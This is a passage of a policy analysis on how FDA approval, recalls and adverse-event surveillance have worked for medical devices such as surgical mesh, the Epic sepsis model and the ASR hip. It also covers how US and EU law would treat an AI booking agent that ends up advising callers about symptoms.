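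Surgical mesh is the best-documented chain of predicates. Mersilene, a polyester mesh for repairing hernias, was on sale before 1976, when Congress first required evidence of safety for devices. In the 1990s Boston Scientific used it as the predicate for ProteGen, a sling for the pelvic floor. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* reports that nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor, and *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* recounts that the FDA cleared ProteGen without clinical testing. In 1999 a study of 34 women with the sling found that it had eroded through the vaginal wall in half of them. Boston Scientific recalled 20,000 devices. Heneghan and Jefferson (2023) point out in *Trans vaginal mesh. Part 1* that the FDA still went on clearing vaginal meshes that cited ProteGen as their predicate.

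A small trial would probably have revealed the problem. The 34 women may not have been typical, but even if only one patient in ten suffers erosion, a trial of 30 women has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one case, if it lasts long enough for erosion to develop. The FDA could have demanded such a trial. By the time doctors discovered the fault, thousands of women could already have received the sling.

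*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of 77 meshes of all kinds that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Their ancestry included 400 earlier devices, almost all descended from six meshes sold before 1976. One of the six, Mersilene, had 183 descendants. Of the 74 new meshes with a traceable predicate (an earlier device cited to support clearance), 12 descended from meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in their design or materials. A later mesh may have changed the faulty part, but the public summaries rarely contain enough evidence to tell.

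AI devices have similar chains. In 2018 the FDA authorized OsteoDetect, software for detecting bone fractures, through the De Novo route. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues found in *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) that Transpara, software for detecting breast lesions on mammograms, claimed equivalence to OsteoDetect and then became the most common predicate for later breast devices. Another descendant of OsteoDetect detects collapsed lungs.

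This practice has some justification, because all these programs mark suspicious areas on an image for a doctor, and a company can submit test results for its own product as well as the comparison. But one program's success at finding fractures is no evidence that another can find tumours, so the evidence that the newer device is safe has to come entirely from those test results. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) reports that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 had a predicate that contained no AI.

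The law allows a company to cite a predicate that has had a Class I recall, the FDA's category for the most dangerous faults. (Class I devices, by contrast, are the least risky.) *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) compared devices descended from such predicates with matched controls, and found that the descendants had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall of their own. An FDA reviewer could look up a predicate's recall history in minutes and treat such a recall as a warning sign.

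### Why stricter review goes with more recalls

We can't tell from recall counts alone whether full premarket approval, the stricter review, catches more faults than 510(k) clearance. Healio (2024) reported that 71 per cent of the 157 heart devices with Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022 had come through the 510(k) route. The FDA clears about 90 devices by that route for every one it fully approves, so most recalled devices would have 510(k) clearance even if the two routes were equally safe.

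*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) corrected for this by following every device authorized by either route from 2008 to 2017.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 10.7 per cent | 27.1 per cent |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 0.8 per cent | 5.2 per cent |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6 per cent | 32.0 per cent |

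The FDA reserves premarket approval, its strict review, for devices that are risky to begin with. This is the main reason the higher recall rate for those devices in the table doesn't show that strict review makes devices more dangerous. Suppose that 60 per cent of risky devices would need a recall without a strict review and 30 per cent with one, while 10 per cent of ordinary devices need a recall after a light review. Strict review would then halve recalls among risky devices, but they would still be recalled three times as often as ordinary ones.

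Recalls also depend on someone looking for faults. The FDA requires follow-up studies of fully approved devices more often than of 510(k) devices, and these studies can uncover faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. A significant change to a 510(k) device needs a new clearance and counts as a new device, whereas a fully approved device can go through dozens of changes under its original number, and a recall caused by any of them counts against the original. Schmitt (2023), in *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests*, reports that such changes were associated with about a 30 per cent higher risk of recall.

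Comparing fully approved devices with one another avoids some of these problems. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 high-risk devices approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35 per cent had had a serious recall, a median of 2.6 years after approval. The main studies behind the approvals had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) quotes the research team's conclusion that evaluation before sale has limited ability to predict safety afterwards.

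About 72 per cent of the recalls had causes that dated from before approval, most often in the design, so premarket review could have found at least some of these faults. The quality of the evidence also seems to have mattered for Class I recalls, the most serious kind. They affected 33 per cent of devices whose main study had no control group, but only 6 per cent of those with a control group treated at the same time. However, only 20 devices had a Class I recall, and most of the other characteristics the team examined showed no clear link with recalls.

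### Failures that review stops

All these studies start with devices that the FDA authorized. If a company abandons a dangerous device because the FDA asks for a trial, the device is never authorized and can't be recalled. Recall counts therefore show what review misses but provide almost no information about the dangerous devices it keeps off the market.

Figures on refusals are scarce and old. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites a government audit of submissions between 2003 and 2007. The FDA cleared 90 per cent of 13,199 submissions for class I and II devices through the 510(k) route, and approved 78 per cent of 217 original applications for premarket approval. About 1,300 submissions and 48 applications didn't succeed. Some of those devices may have been dangerous, and others may have lacked a document that the company later supplied.

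Like OpenAI's approval rate, the figures also leave out companies that never applied and those that fixed a fault while running a required test. Review may do the most good for the second group, but their results look like ordinary approvals in the records. The FDA or a model provider could show this effect by publishing the faults that applicants corrected during review.

Surgical mesh is an exception, because the products the FDA refused were already on sale. Surgeons used it for vaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop against the vaginal wall. After years of complaints, the FDA moved mesh for this use into class III in 2016, which meant its makers had to apply for premarket approval. According to the FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh Implants*, Boston Scientific and Coloplast failed to give reasonable assurance that their three remaining products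 were safe and effective, and the agency ordered them to stop sales on 16 April 2019. The American Hospital Association (2019) quoted the FDA as wanting evidence that the meshes "worked better than surgery without the use of mesh".

All three products had reached the market with 510(k) clearance, so the FDA made opposite decisions about them under two different standards. The later reviewers had an advantage because years of use had made the complications well known. But the FDA's stated reason was the lack of evidence of benefit, and it could have asked for that evidence before the first sale.

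### Approval and lawsuits

Lawsuits can also expose a faulty product, because they can force a company to hand over internal test results and complaints that it would never publish. Approval can remove this source of evidence. Federal law forbids states from setting safety requirements for a device that differ from the FDA's or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court applied this rule to ordinary injury claims about a device with full premarket approval. A patient injured by such a device generally can't ask a jury to find that its FDA-approved design or warnings were inadequate. A 510(k) clearance generally doesn't give a manufacturer this protection.

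Sreekumar and Horton describe exceptions in both directions. Patients can still sue over a fully approved device if the maker broke FDA rules, for instance by failing to report incidents, and state law imposes a matching duty. Some courts have barred claims about 510(k) devices where the FDA had set specific requirements for that type of device. In their reading, the result depends on whether the agency examined the feature in dispute, such as the label.

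Because mesh makers had only 510(k) clearance, patients could sue them. *Transvaginal mesh failure* (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of cases under way at more than 100,000. *FDA Halts All US Sales of Surgical Mesh* (Brennan, 2019) notes that the FDA's 2019 order came after thousands of lawsuits and a spike in reports of harm, though that doesn't show that the lawsuits led to the order. Full approval in the 1990s would have barred many of these claims, but it would also have required clinical evidence that the makers may not have been able to produce. Patients would be worst off under a weak review that still blocked lawsuits.

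A model provider's approval has no such legal effect, because a private company can't cancel a patient's right to sue. The approval might help patients in court, since a reviewer's notes would show what the provider knew about the booking agent before launch. This gives the provider a reason to ask fewer questions or write less down.

### What carries over to a model provider's review

The outcome of the mesh decisions depended heavily on the standard of evidence, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on approval by model providers. Congress set the standard for premarket approval, and the FDA can't waive it when it is busy. No law sets how much evidence a model provider must demand, so a provider can choose a strict standard and drop it a year later, much as OpenAI dropped its whole review.

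A provider with thousands of applications would also be tempted to approve agents because they resemble ones it has already approved. It might approve a booking agent for hair salons, then a similar one for dentists, and then one for family doctors because it resembles the dentists' agent. The software barely changes, but some people who call a family doctor have chest pain. The provider would therefore have to require new tests whenever the callers or the consequences of a mistake change, even if the software stays the same. It would also need to record which earlier approvals each decision relied on, so that a failure at one clinic would lead it to re-examine every similar agent.

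A provider could do this much faster than the FDA, by cutting off an agent's access within minutes. Of the 182 device recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. The recall rates themselves apply poorly to agents, because about 78 per cent of authorized AI devices are in radiology, where a doctor usually sees the result before anyone acts on it, while the booking agent speaks directly to patients.

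Outsiders would also find it much harder to check a provider's decisions. Researchers could link missing evidence to recalls only because the FDA publishes its authorizations, evidence summaries for many of them, and the recalls.

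## What surveillance of medical devices has caught and missed

Surveillance depends on somebody noticing a failure, reporting it and acting before many more people are exposed. The FDA receives more than two million reports of suspected deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. These reports have helped to expose some serious faults, though sometimes only after years of use. Reporting works worst when software gives a plausible wrong answer, the kind of fault a booking agent would have.

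### From the bedside to a recall

Suppose an infusion pump delivers a drug too fast and seriously injures a hospital patient. For the injury to be reported, a nurse has to suspect the pump, rather than the illness or the prescribed dose, and tell the hospital's safety staff. The hospital then has ten working days to inform the manufacturer, and usually doesn't have to tell the FDA.

Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a device is deficient counts as a complaint, and the manufacturer must evaluate it. If the complaint involves a reportable injury, the manufacturer normally has 30 days to report it to the FDA. The FDA adds new reports to MAUDE once a month, so even if everyone meets the deadlines, the public may not see the report until about ten weeks after the hospital learned of the injury.

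The report names the pump and its maker, classifies the event as a death, serious injury or malfunction, and gives a coded description of the problem. It also includes a written account of what happened and the manufacturer's findings, which are often added later. The FDA reads it alongside other information about the pump. If the manufacturer traces the injury to a software fault, it may recall every pump of that model to install a fix. The 30-day deadline applies only to the report, and finding the cause can take much longer.

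If a nurse notices that an infusion pump is running too fast and stops it in time, the hospital doesn't have to report anything. The manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but only if it learns of the malfunction. A near miss can therefore go unreported, even though it could reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

Hospitals sometimes fail to report actual harm too. In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals after incidents with two devices (Fenske, 2017). One was the morcellator, a surgical tool that cuts up tissue, which had spread uterine cancer. The other was the duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth into the small intestine, which had spread infections. MAUDE contained no corresponding reports for either set of incidents.

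Individual clinicians also often fail to report harmful events. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals. About 45 per cent of them had encountered a harmful event involving a device, but only 17 per cent had ever reported one. The surveys differed widely, so these averages are rough.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

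The number of reports about a device depends on three things:

*reports* = *N* × *f* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of times people used the device, *f* is the share of uses that failed, and *r* is the share of failures that someone reported. MAUDE contains the number of reports but neither *N* nor *r*, so nobody can work out *f* from it. Suppose one device is used a million times and fails once in 1,000 uses, while another is used 100,000 times and fails once in 100. If people report a tenth of failures in both cases, each device produces a hundred reports, even though the second fails ten times as often.

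The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using reports to compare devices or to track a failure rate over time. Reports might rise because a device is getting worse, because more people are using it, or because a news story has prompted people to report old injuries.

Researchers who want to calculate an event rate have to guess how many patients received the device. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* concerns magnetic rods that surgeons implant in children with curved spines. The research team found 1,016 reported events but couldn't get the number of children from the manufacturer. Earlier data showed 3,000 patients worldwide by May 2019, and the team assumed another 3,000 by late 2023, which makes about one event for every six children. If 9,000 more children had received rods instead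 of 3,000, the rate would be about one event for every 12. Counting unreported events would raise the rate.

Reports can still reveal that a problem exists. One report of a pump catching fire is enough to start an investigation, whatever the rate. When some bad outcomes are normal, a count of uses is essential for judging whether a device produces too many of them.

### Late and incomplete reports

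Manufacturers submit most of the reports in MAUDE, so the system depends heavily on them reporting on time. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. The researchers compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

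| Time from manufacturer's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0 per cent |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5 per cent |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1 per cent |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5 per cent |

About 14 per cent of adverse event reports for medical devices demonstrably missed the deadline, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Another 15 per cent lacked the data needed to tell whether they were late. BMJ Group states that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes both groups. Schneider (2025) describes the total more accurately in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*.

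Reports about class III devices, the riskiest class, were late most often. Of those with usable dates, 22.4 per cent were late, compared with 6.9 per cent for class I. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so the FDA could greatly reduce late reporting by pressing a few companies. The study understates the full delay because it measures delay from when the manufacturer hears of an event, not from when the patient is hurt.

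*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports on a newer study that concluded the FDA had let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate and delayed information. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 events went uncounted as a result. That is a small number compared with two million reports a year, but the undercount could hide a serious fault if many of the missing events involved the same device.

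For two decades the FDA also kept many reports out of public view by letting some manufacturers file summaries outside MAUDE. It released millions of these reports only when it closed the programme in 2019, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*. Some manufacturers may still report malfunctions in quarterly summaries. The FDA designed its new reporting system to publish in near real time, and Morgan Lewis expects it to show device reports going back to 1986. Faster publication will let outsiders spot patterns sooner, but it won't make up for the delay when a manufacturer sends a report six months late.

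### Wrong answers that nobody reports

Between April and August 2026, the FDA counted 172,790 reports that an implant, such as a false tooth, had not fused with the bone (coded "Failure to Osseointegrate") and 11,850 reports coded "Computer Software Problem". Patients notice when a false tooth comes loose, but they may never find out that software gave them a wrong answer.

The contrast was greater for software that is itself a medical device. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counts 215 reports under the relevant product codes from 2015 to 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. Such software may be safer than a pump, and far fewer people may have used it, but its failures are also harder to see.

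In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI devices with 943 MAUDE reports filed between 2010 and 2023. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of the reports. Most of the reports about the microbe machine concerned misidentifications, and the main complaint about the monitor was incorrect readings.

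So people do report wrong outputs, but users of these two products have ways to check them that the booking agent's callers lack. A laboratory can identify a microbe by another method, and a person with diabetes can take a second reading or notice that the number doesn't match how they feel.

The reports often contained too little information for an investigation. None of the 943 included the location of the event, 32 per cent lacked its date (compared with 22 per cent for devices in general), and 30 per cent lacked the reporter's occupation (compared with 13 per cent). Location matters particularly for AI because a program that works at one hospital may do badly with another's patients. The glucose monitor's maker tried to follow up some complaints, but one user refused to help and another never replied.

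The categories were unreliable too. Both reports classed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and the available information linked neither death to the device. A hospital patient got a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that uses scans to analyse blood flow to the heart, but later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The maker reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, both classed as malfunctions, but in each case it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Ranking these devices by number of reports or deaths would overlook those failures.

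Babic and colleagues also explain why some faults could not appear in MAUDE even if everyone followed the rules. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That isn't a malfunction, because one patient in five with that score should be healthy. Now suppose the program gives the same score to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. The program is wrong, but no single patient's case shows it, and reports under the rules cover single cases.

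In their second example, which is similar to the booking agent, a hospital installs AI software in a triage department, and the doctors ignore it because they find it useless. They don't report a malfunction, because nothing has broken and nobody has been hurt. The manufacturer and the FDA therefore receive no reports, just as they would if the software worked well.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that, of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, 5.2 per cent had a reported adverse event and 5.8 per cent had a recall. At least a few manufacturers must therefore have recalled devices that had no reported event, perhaps after finding a fault in their own checks.

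Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have retrained a device or learned that its conditions of use have changed. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar results, which would catch problems that no patient could report. However, a manufacturer can only report changes it knows about. If callers start describing symptoms to a clinic's booking agent, even the clinic may not know that anything has changed.

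### Planned and ordered studies

A manufacturer can follow a defined group of patients instead of relying on reports. Few AI devices seem to have such a study, though a widely repeated figure overstates what is known. Dolin and colleagues state that only 9 per cent of AI health tools include a surveillance plan, a figure that comes from a review by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues. In a 2024 preprint of that review, *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, they read the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices and found that 62 contained a prospective study for surveillance after sale.

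The 9 per cent figure therefore measures how often the public documents describe a follow-up study, not how many manufacturers plan to monitor their devices. The review suggests that the figure is low because only two of the 692 devices were in class III, so the FDA could rarely demand a study as a condition of premarket approval.

The FDA can order a 522 study of some class II devices already on sale, but its record with these orders is mixed. The US Government Accountability Office counted 392 orders between May 2008 and February 2015, and found that nearly nine in ten were inactive by the end of that period. The FDA had ended some because the question no longer mattered and had merged others. In other cases, the manufacturer had stopped selling the device.

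An order to study a device can take it off the market without producing much evidence, as happened with surgical mesh. The FDA cleared the first mesh specifically for vaginal repair of prolapse in 2002. By October 2008 it had received more than 1,000 reports of complications from vaginal mesh and warned surgeons. In January 2012 it began ordering studies, and it eventually issued 131 orders to 34 manufacturers of mesh for prolapse. Most of them stopped selling it for that use. That ended new use of their products, but women who already had the mesh learned little about their own risk. The last products stayed on sale until 2019, 17 years after the first clearance.

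The duodenoscope orders produced better evidence. In October 2015 the FDA told the three companies that sold the devices in the United States to test whether hospitals could clean them properly. By March 2018 all three were so far behind that the agency sent them warning letters. Results began to arrive that year, and by April 2019 up to 5.4 per cent of properly collected samples contained organisms likely to cause disease. That August the FDA advised hospitals to move to designs with disposable parts. The studies found what the hospitals' reports had not, because staff tested a set number of devices whether or not anyone had fallen ill. But the studies took more than three years to produce this evidence, and hospitals kept using the devices throughout.

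### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to many American hospitals, added a tool that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The tool had not gone through FDA review, so no regulator had checked Epic's claims about its accuracy.

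A team at the University of Michigan's hospital did check them. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold the team tested, the tool produced these results:

| Measure | Result |
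|---|---|
| Stays that triggered an alert | 6,971 (18 per cent) |
| Sepsis cases detected (sensitivity) | 843 of 2,552 (33 per cent) |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 (67 per cent) |
| Flagged stays that involved sepsis | 12 per cent |
| Sepsis cases detected in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics | 183 |

The last row matters most to patients, because an alert is useful mainly if staff haven't already acted. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays to find one patient in that row. The tool gave a higher score to a stay with sepsis than to one without 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent.

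The tool also behaved differently when conditions changed. A second study, which Dolin and colleagues cite, counted its alerts at 24 hospitals before and during the covid-19 pandemic. The daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent within weeks. The Michigan hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because so many were false alarms.

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis tool, changed how it defined the onset of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the tool on their own patients' data before using it. That September the FDA published guidance that treated software as a medical device if it uses a patient's data to warn of sepsis. The guidance set out the agency's reading of the law but did not order hospitals to stop using tools they already had.

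Reports of harm would probably not have exposed the weakness. When the tool missed a case, staff saw no alert, which is also what they saw when a patient was healthy. If the patient died, the death could be put down to sepsis alone. Michigan could measure the misses because it had a score and an eventual diagnosis for every patient, including those who triggered no alert. Even so, the results appeared about 20 months after the last patients in the study were in hospital, and other hospitals were using the tool throughout that time.

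Surveillance by an outside hospital succeeded here, but the case also supports approval before deployment. The Michigan team used existing records, so a reviewer could have required Epic to run the same comparison before anyone relied on the tool, at a hospital that had played no part in building it. This would not have exposed any patients to the tool.

### A registry that found a failing hip

The ASR was a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. Surgeons outside the United States began using it in 2003, and the FDA cleared one version, the ASR XL, in 2005. Some artificial hips fail and need a second operation, so a report of one failed ASR would have been little evidence that it failed more often than other hips.

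Australia could measure how often patients needed a hip implant replaced because it has a national registry of joint replacements. Hospitals record each operation with the patient and the exact implant. If a surgeon later replaces the implant, the hospital records that too, and the registry's staff link the two operations. This tells them how many people have a given hip and how many needed another operation. From 2007 they identified the ASR hip as having more repeat operations than expected.

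De Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) reported in *Five-Year Results of the ASR XL Acetabular System and the ASR Hip Resurfacing System* that surgeons had replaced 9.3 per cent of ASR XL hips within five years, compared with 3.4 per cent of other conventional hip replacements. Among 1,000 patients, that means about 93 repeat operations instead of 34, a difference far larger than chance would produce. A surgeon with only a dozen such patients could not have been sure there was a difference.

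DePuy withdrew its ASR hip implant from Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after British registry data also showed high failure rates. By then, about 93,000 people had received one. The Australian registry had detected the problem roughly three years before the worldwide recall, but its staff could only publish their findings and had no power to stop sales.

The United States has tried to build something similar by linking registries, health records and insurance claims. Progress has been slow, partly because linking a patient's outcome to a device requires knowing which device the patient had. The FDA requires an identifying code on the labels of class II and III devices, but RAPS reports that hospitals have struggled to get the codes into their electronic records.

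A booking agent would make some of this easier, because the software can log every call and the version of the model that answered it, which gives an exact count of uses. The logs alone would not show what happened to callers afterwards, but if a health system or insurer linked the logs to hospital admissions, it could count how many callers had a heart attack within a week of being offered an ordinary appointment, and compare the agent with human receptionists. That count would include the man with chest pain even if neither he nor his family connected a heart attack with the call.

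## Whether either regime reaches an agent used for a new purpose

Approval and surveillance both depend on knowing what an agent does. A reviewer tests the booking agent for the job on the application form, but that job can change after the review, often without anyone deciding to change it. A health system would compare the agent with human receptionists only if someone suspected that callers were describing heart attacks to it. Most duties under US and EU law depend on the purpose that a company or deployer intends, so an agent can do risky work for a long time without coming under the rules for that work.

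### How the FDA decides what a product is for

The FDA infers intent partly from a product's labels, design and distribution. Under the federal rule reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a company's knowledge that people are using its product for a purpose it doesn't advertise can also be evidence of intent.

Device makers have some protection from this. Doctors may use an authorized device in ways the FDA never reviewed, and the agency won't conclude that the maker intends such a use solely because the maker knows about it. The protection applies only when the FDA has authorized the device or exempted it from 510(k) review and a health professional is using it. A chatbot that patients consult about chest pain meets neither condition. So if a company knows that many people use its chatbot for medical advice, the FDA could in principle argue that the company intends that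 use. MedTech Dive, however, describes commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's current purview.

A later seller can also change the intended use. If a software company sells a booking agent and a reseller markets it as a symptom checker, the reseller has to supply labelling for the new use. The rule is less clear for a clinic that adapts the agent for its own callers, because the clinic isn't selling anything.

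One product can have both exempt functions and device functions, and the FDA reviews the device functions. The agent's booking function could stay exempt while its medical advice counted as a device function. But this approach works best when someone has listed the functions, and nobody listed medical advice for the booking agent. The FDA acknowledged in 2024 that generative AI's flexibility can make it hard to confirm the bounds of a device's intended use, and therefore hard to decide its risk class.

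### What the FDA exempts

US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
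3. It makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The booking agent fails the third condition once it advises a caller, because the FDA regards software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning.

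In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on software that gives a professional a single recommendation. It no longer intends to enforce device rules for it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An opinion article in STAT, *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), warns that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. The concern is reasonable for doctors' tools, but the change doesn't cover advice to patients.

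The FDA chooses not to regulate some kinds of software that may be medical devices because it considers them lower-risk. These include software that gives users a questionnaire about their symptoms and recommends a type of health care facility. A chatbot that tells a man with chest pain to go to an emergency department is doing something similar, although an open-ended conversation isn't a questionnaire. Yet the agency's discussion paper of August 2026 gave advice about chest pain as an example of a function where an error could do serious harm. If the FDA adopts that view, it will probably have to narrow the exemption.

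Small differences in design could therefore change the booking agent's legal status:

| What the agent does | Probable status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Books appointments and ignores symptoms | Office software |
| Passes every caller who mentions a symptom to a receptionist | Probably still office software |
| Asks fixed questions about symptoms and suggests where to go | Possibly a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
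| Advises in free conversation whether chest pain is an emergency | A device if someone intends this use, with enforcement uncertain |
| Recognises a possible heart attack and alerts a nurse | Probably a device |

The last row follows from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing. Officials at the briefing said that software is a device if, for example, it detects a stroke or sepsis from a patient's information and alerts a professional. A company that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to make its agent ignore symptoms, or at least not assess them. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by doing administrative work.

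FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products for stress, sleep, fitness and similar concerns. A company can claim that its app helps people manage stress, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes two kinds of exempt software. Congress excluded software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. For software that links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, and it could start enforcing them without new legislation.

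A product loses the wellness exemption if it prompts users to take a specific clinical action. It is allowed to suggest that seeing a professional could help when a reading is out of range, provided it names no disease. Read literally, these rules give the maker of a stress app a reason to be vague when a user with chest pain needs a clear instruction. The FDA might not object to an emergency message in practice, but a cautious company could still leave it out.

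### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

UpDoc, a diabetes app, shows how a conversational product can come under device rules. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 for medication management in adults with type 2 diabetes (FDA, 2025, K253281). A clinician prescribes the app and sets the insulin plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, and the app calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan.

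If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't mention, the app locks without trying to interpret it and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This is much safer than letting a booking agent make up a response. A man who mentioned chest pain while entering his blood sugar should be told to get help, provided the software recognised what he said.

Reports conflict on whether UpDoc counts as generative AI. The company says the app uses large language models to talk to patients, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device. The FDA's records don't mention a language model. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* names a "Conversation Service" separate from a "Clinical Service" and requires that any later changes keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always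 produce the same dose.

The FDA's definition may explain the disagreement. In 2024 the agency counted a device as generative AI-enabled only if generative AI was integral to its output or function. It may think that a model which only collects information and reads out a calculated dose doesn't qualify, though that is a narrow reading for an app that patients operate by talking. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) raised the possibility that the company's announcement concerned a newer clearance. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm's note, treats the announced clearance as the December one. The records show that the FDA cleared a conversational insulin app in which fixed rules determine the dose, but not that it approved a language model to make medical decisions.

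UpDoc's maker tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing for the clearance submission. Innolitics points out that the main risk in such a design is that the model misunderstands the patient and passes on the wrong facts. The public summaries don't give a rate for such errors. UpDoc's change control plan doesn't require a new submission when the company revises the symptoms that the system recognises, but it doesn't list replacing the language model as a permitted change.

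### When a change of purpose makes a clinic the legal provider in the EU

EU law deals with repurposing more directly. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its legal provider. The original supplier must then cooperate and hand over the information the new provider needs, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the supplier has a ban like the one in Google's 2025 terms, a clinic that repurposes the system could have to meet all of a provider's duties without the supplier's help.

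The booking agent could become high-risk in two ways. First, Annex III of the Act lists systems that classify emergency calls, decide which calls get an ambulance first, or triage emergency patients. An agent that sorts patients at an emergency department would clearly be on the list. An agent that answers a family doctor's phone line may not be, even if some callers are having heart attacks, because the clinic isn't an emergency service.

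An AI system can also be high-risk through device law. MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), non-binding guidance from EU and national representatives, explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. This covers devices in class IIa and above, which under EU rules generally include software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment. Devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house don't become high-risk this way, although a hospital's own emergency triage system could still be on the Annex III list.

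The difference affects who checks the system before launch. A notified body examines the medical device, whereas the legal provider of a triage system that isn't a device assesses its own compliance. In both cases the provider must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system in use. The AI Act generally requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone died. It leaves most reports about medical devices to device law. Deployers must also monitor high-risk systems and tell the provider about serious incidents.

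Most of these duties don't apply yet. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the Act's start date for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A clinic that turned its booking agent into a triage system in December 2026 would still have to follow existing device law if the agent counted as a device.

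### The two legal systems applied to the booking agent

The law works best when a deployer chooses the new role. It works worst when the role arises during a call.

| How the agent gets the risky role | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic instructs it to tell callers how urgently they need care | The advice is probably a device function, but the FDA might not enforce the rules and the clinic's own duties are unclear | The clinic becomes the legal provider if the new purpose is high-risk |
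| Someone asks a consumer chatbot about chest pain | The company's knowledge could be evidence of intent, but the FDA doesn't currently oversee such chatbots | The user hasn't changed the purpose in law, and private users aren't deployers |
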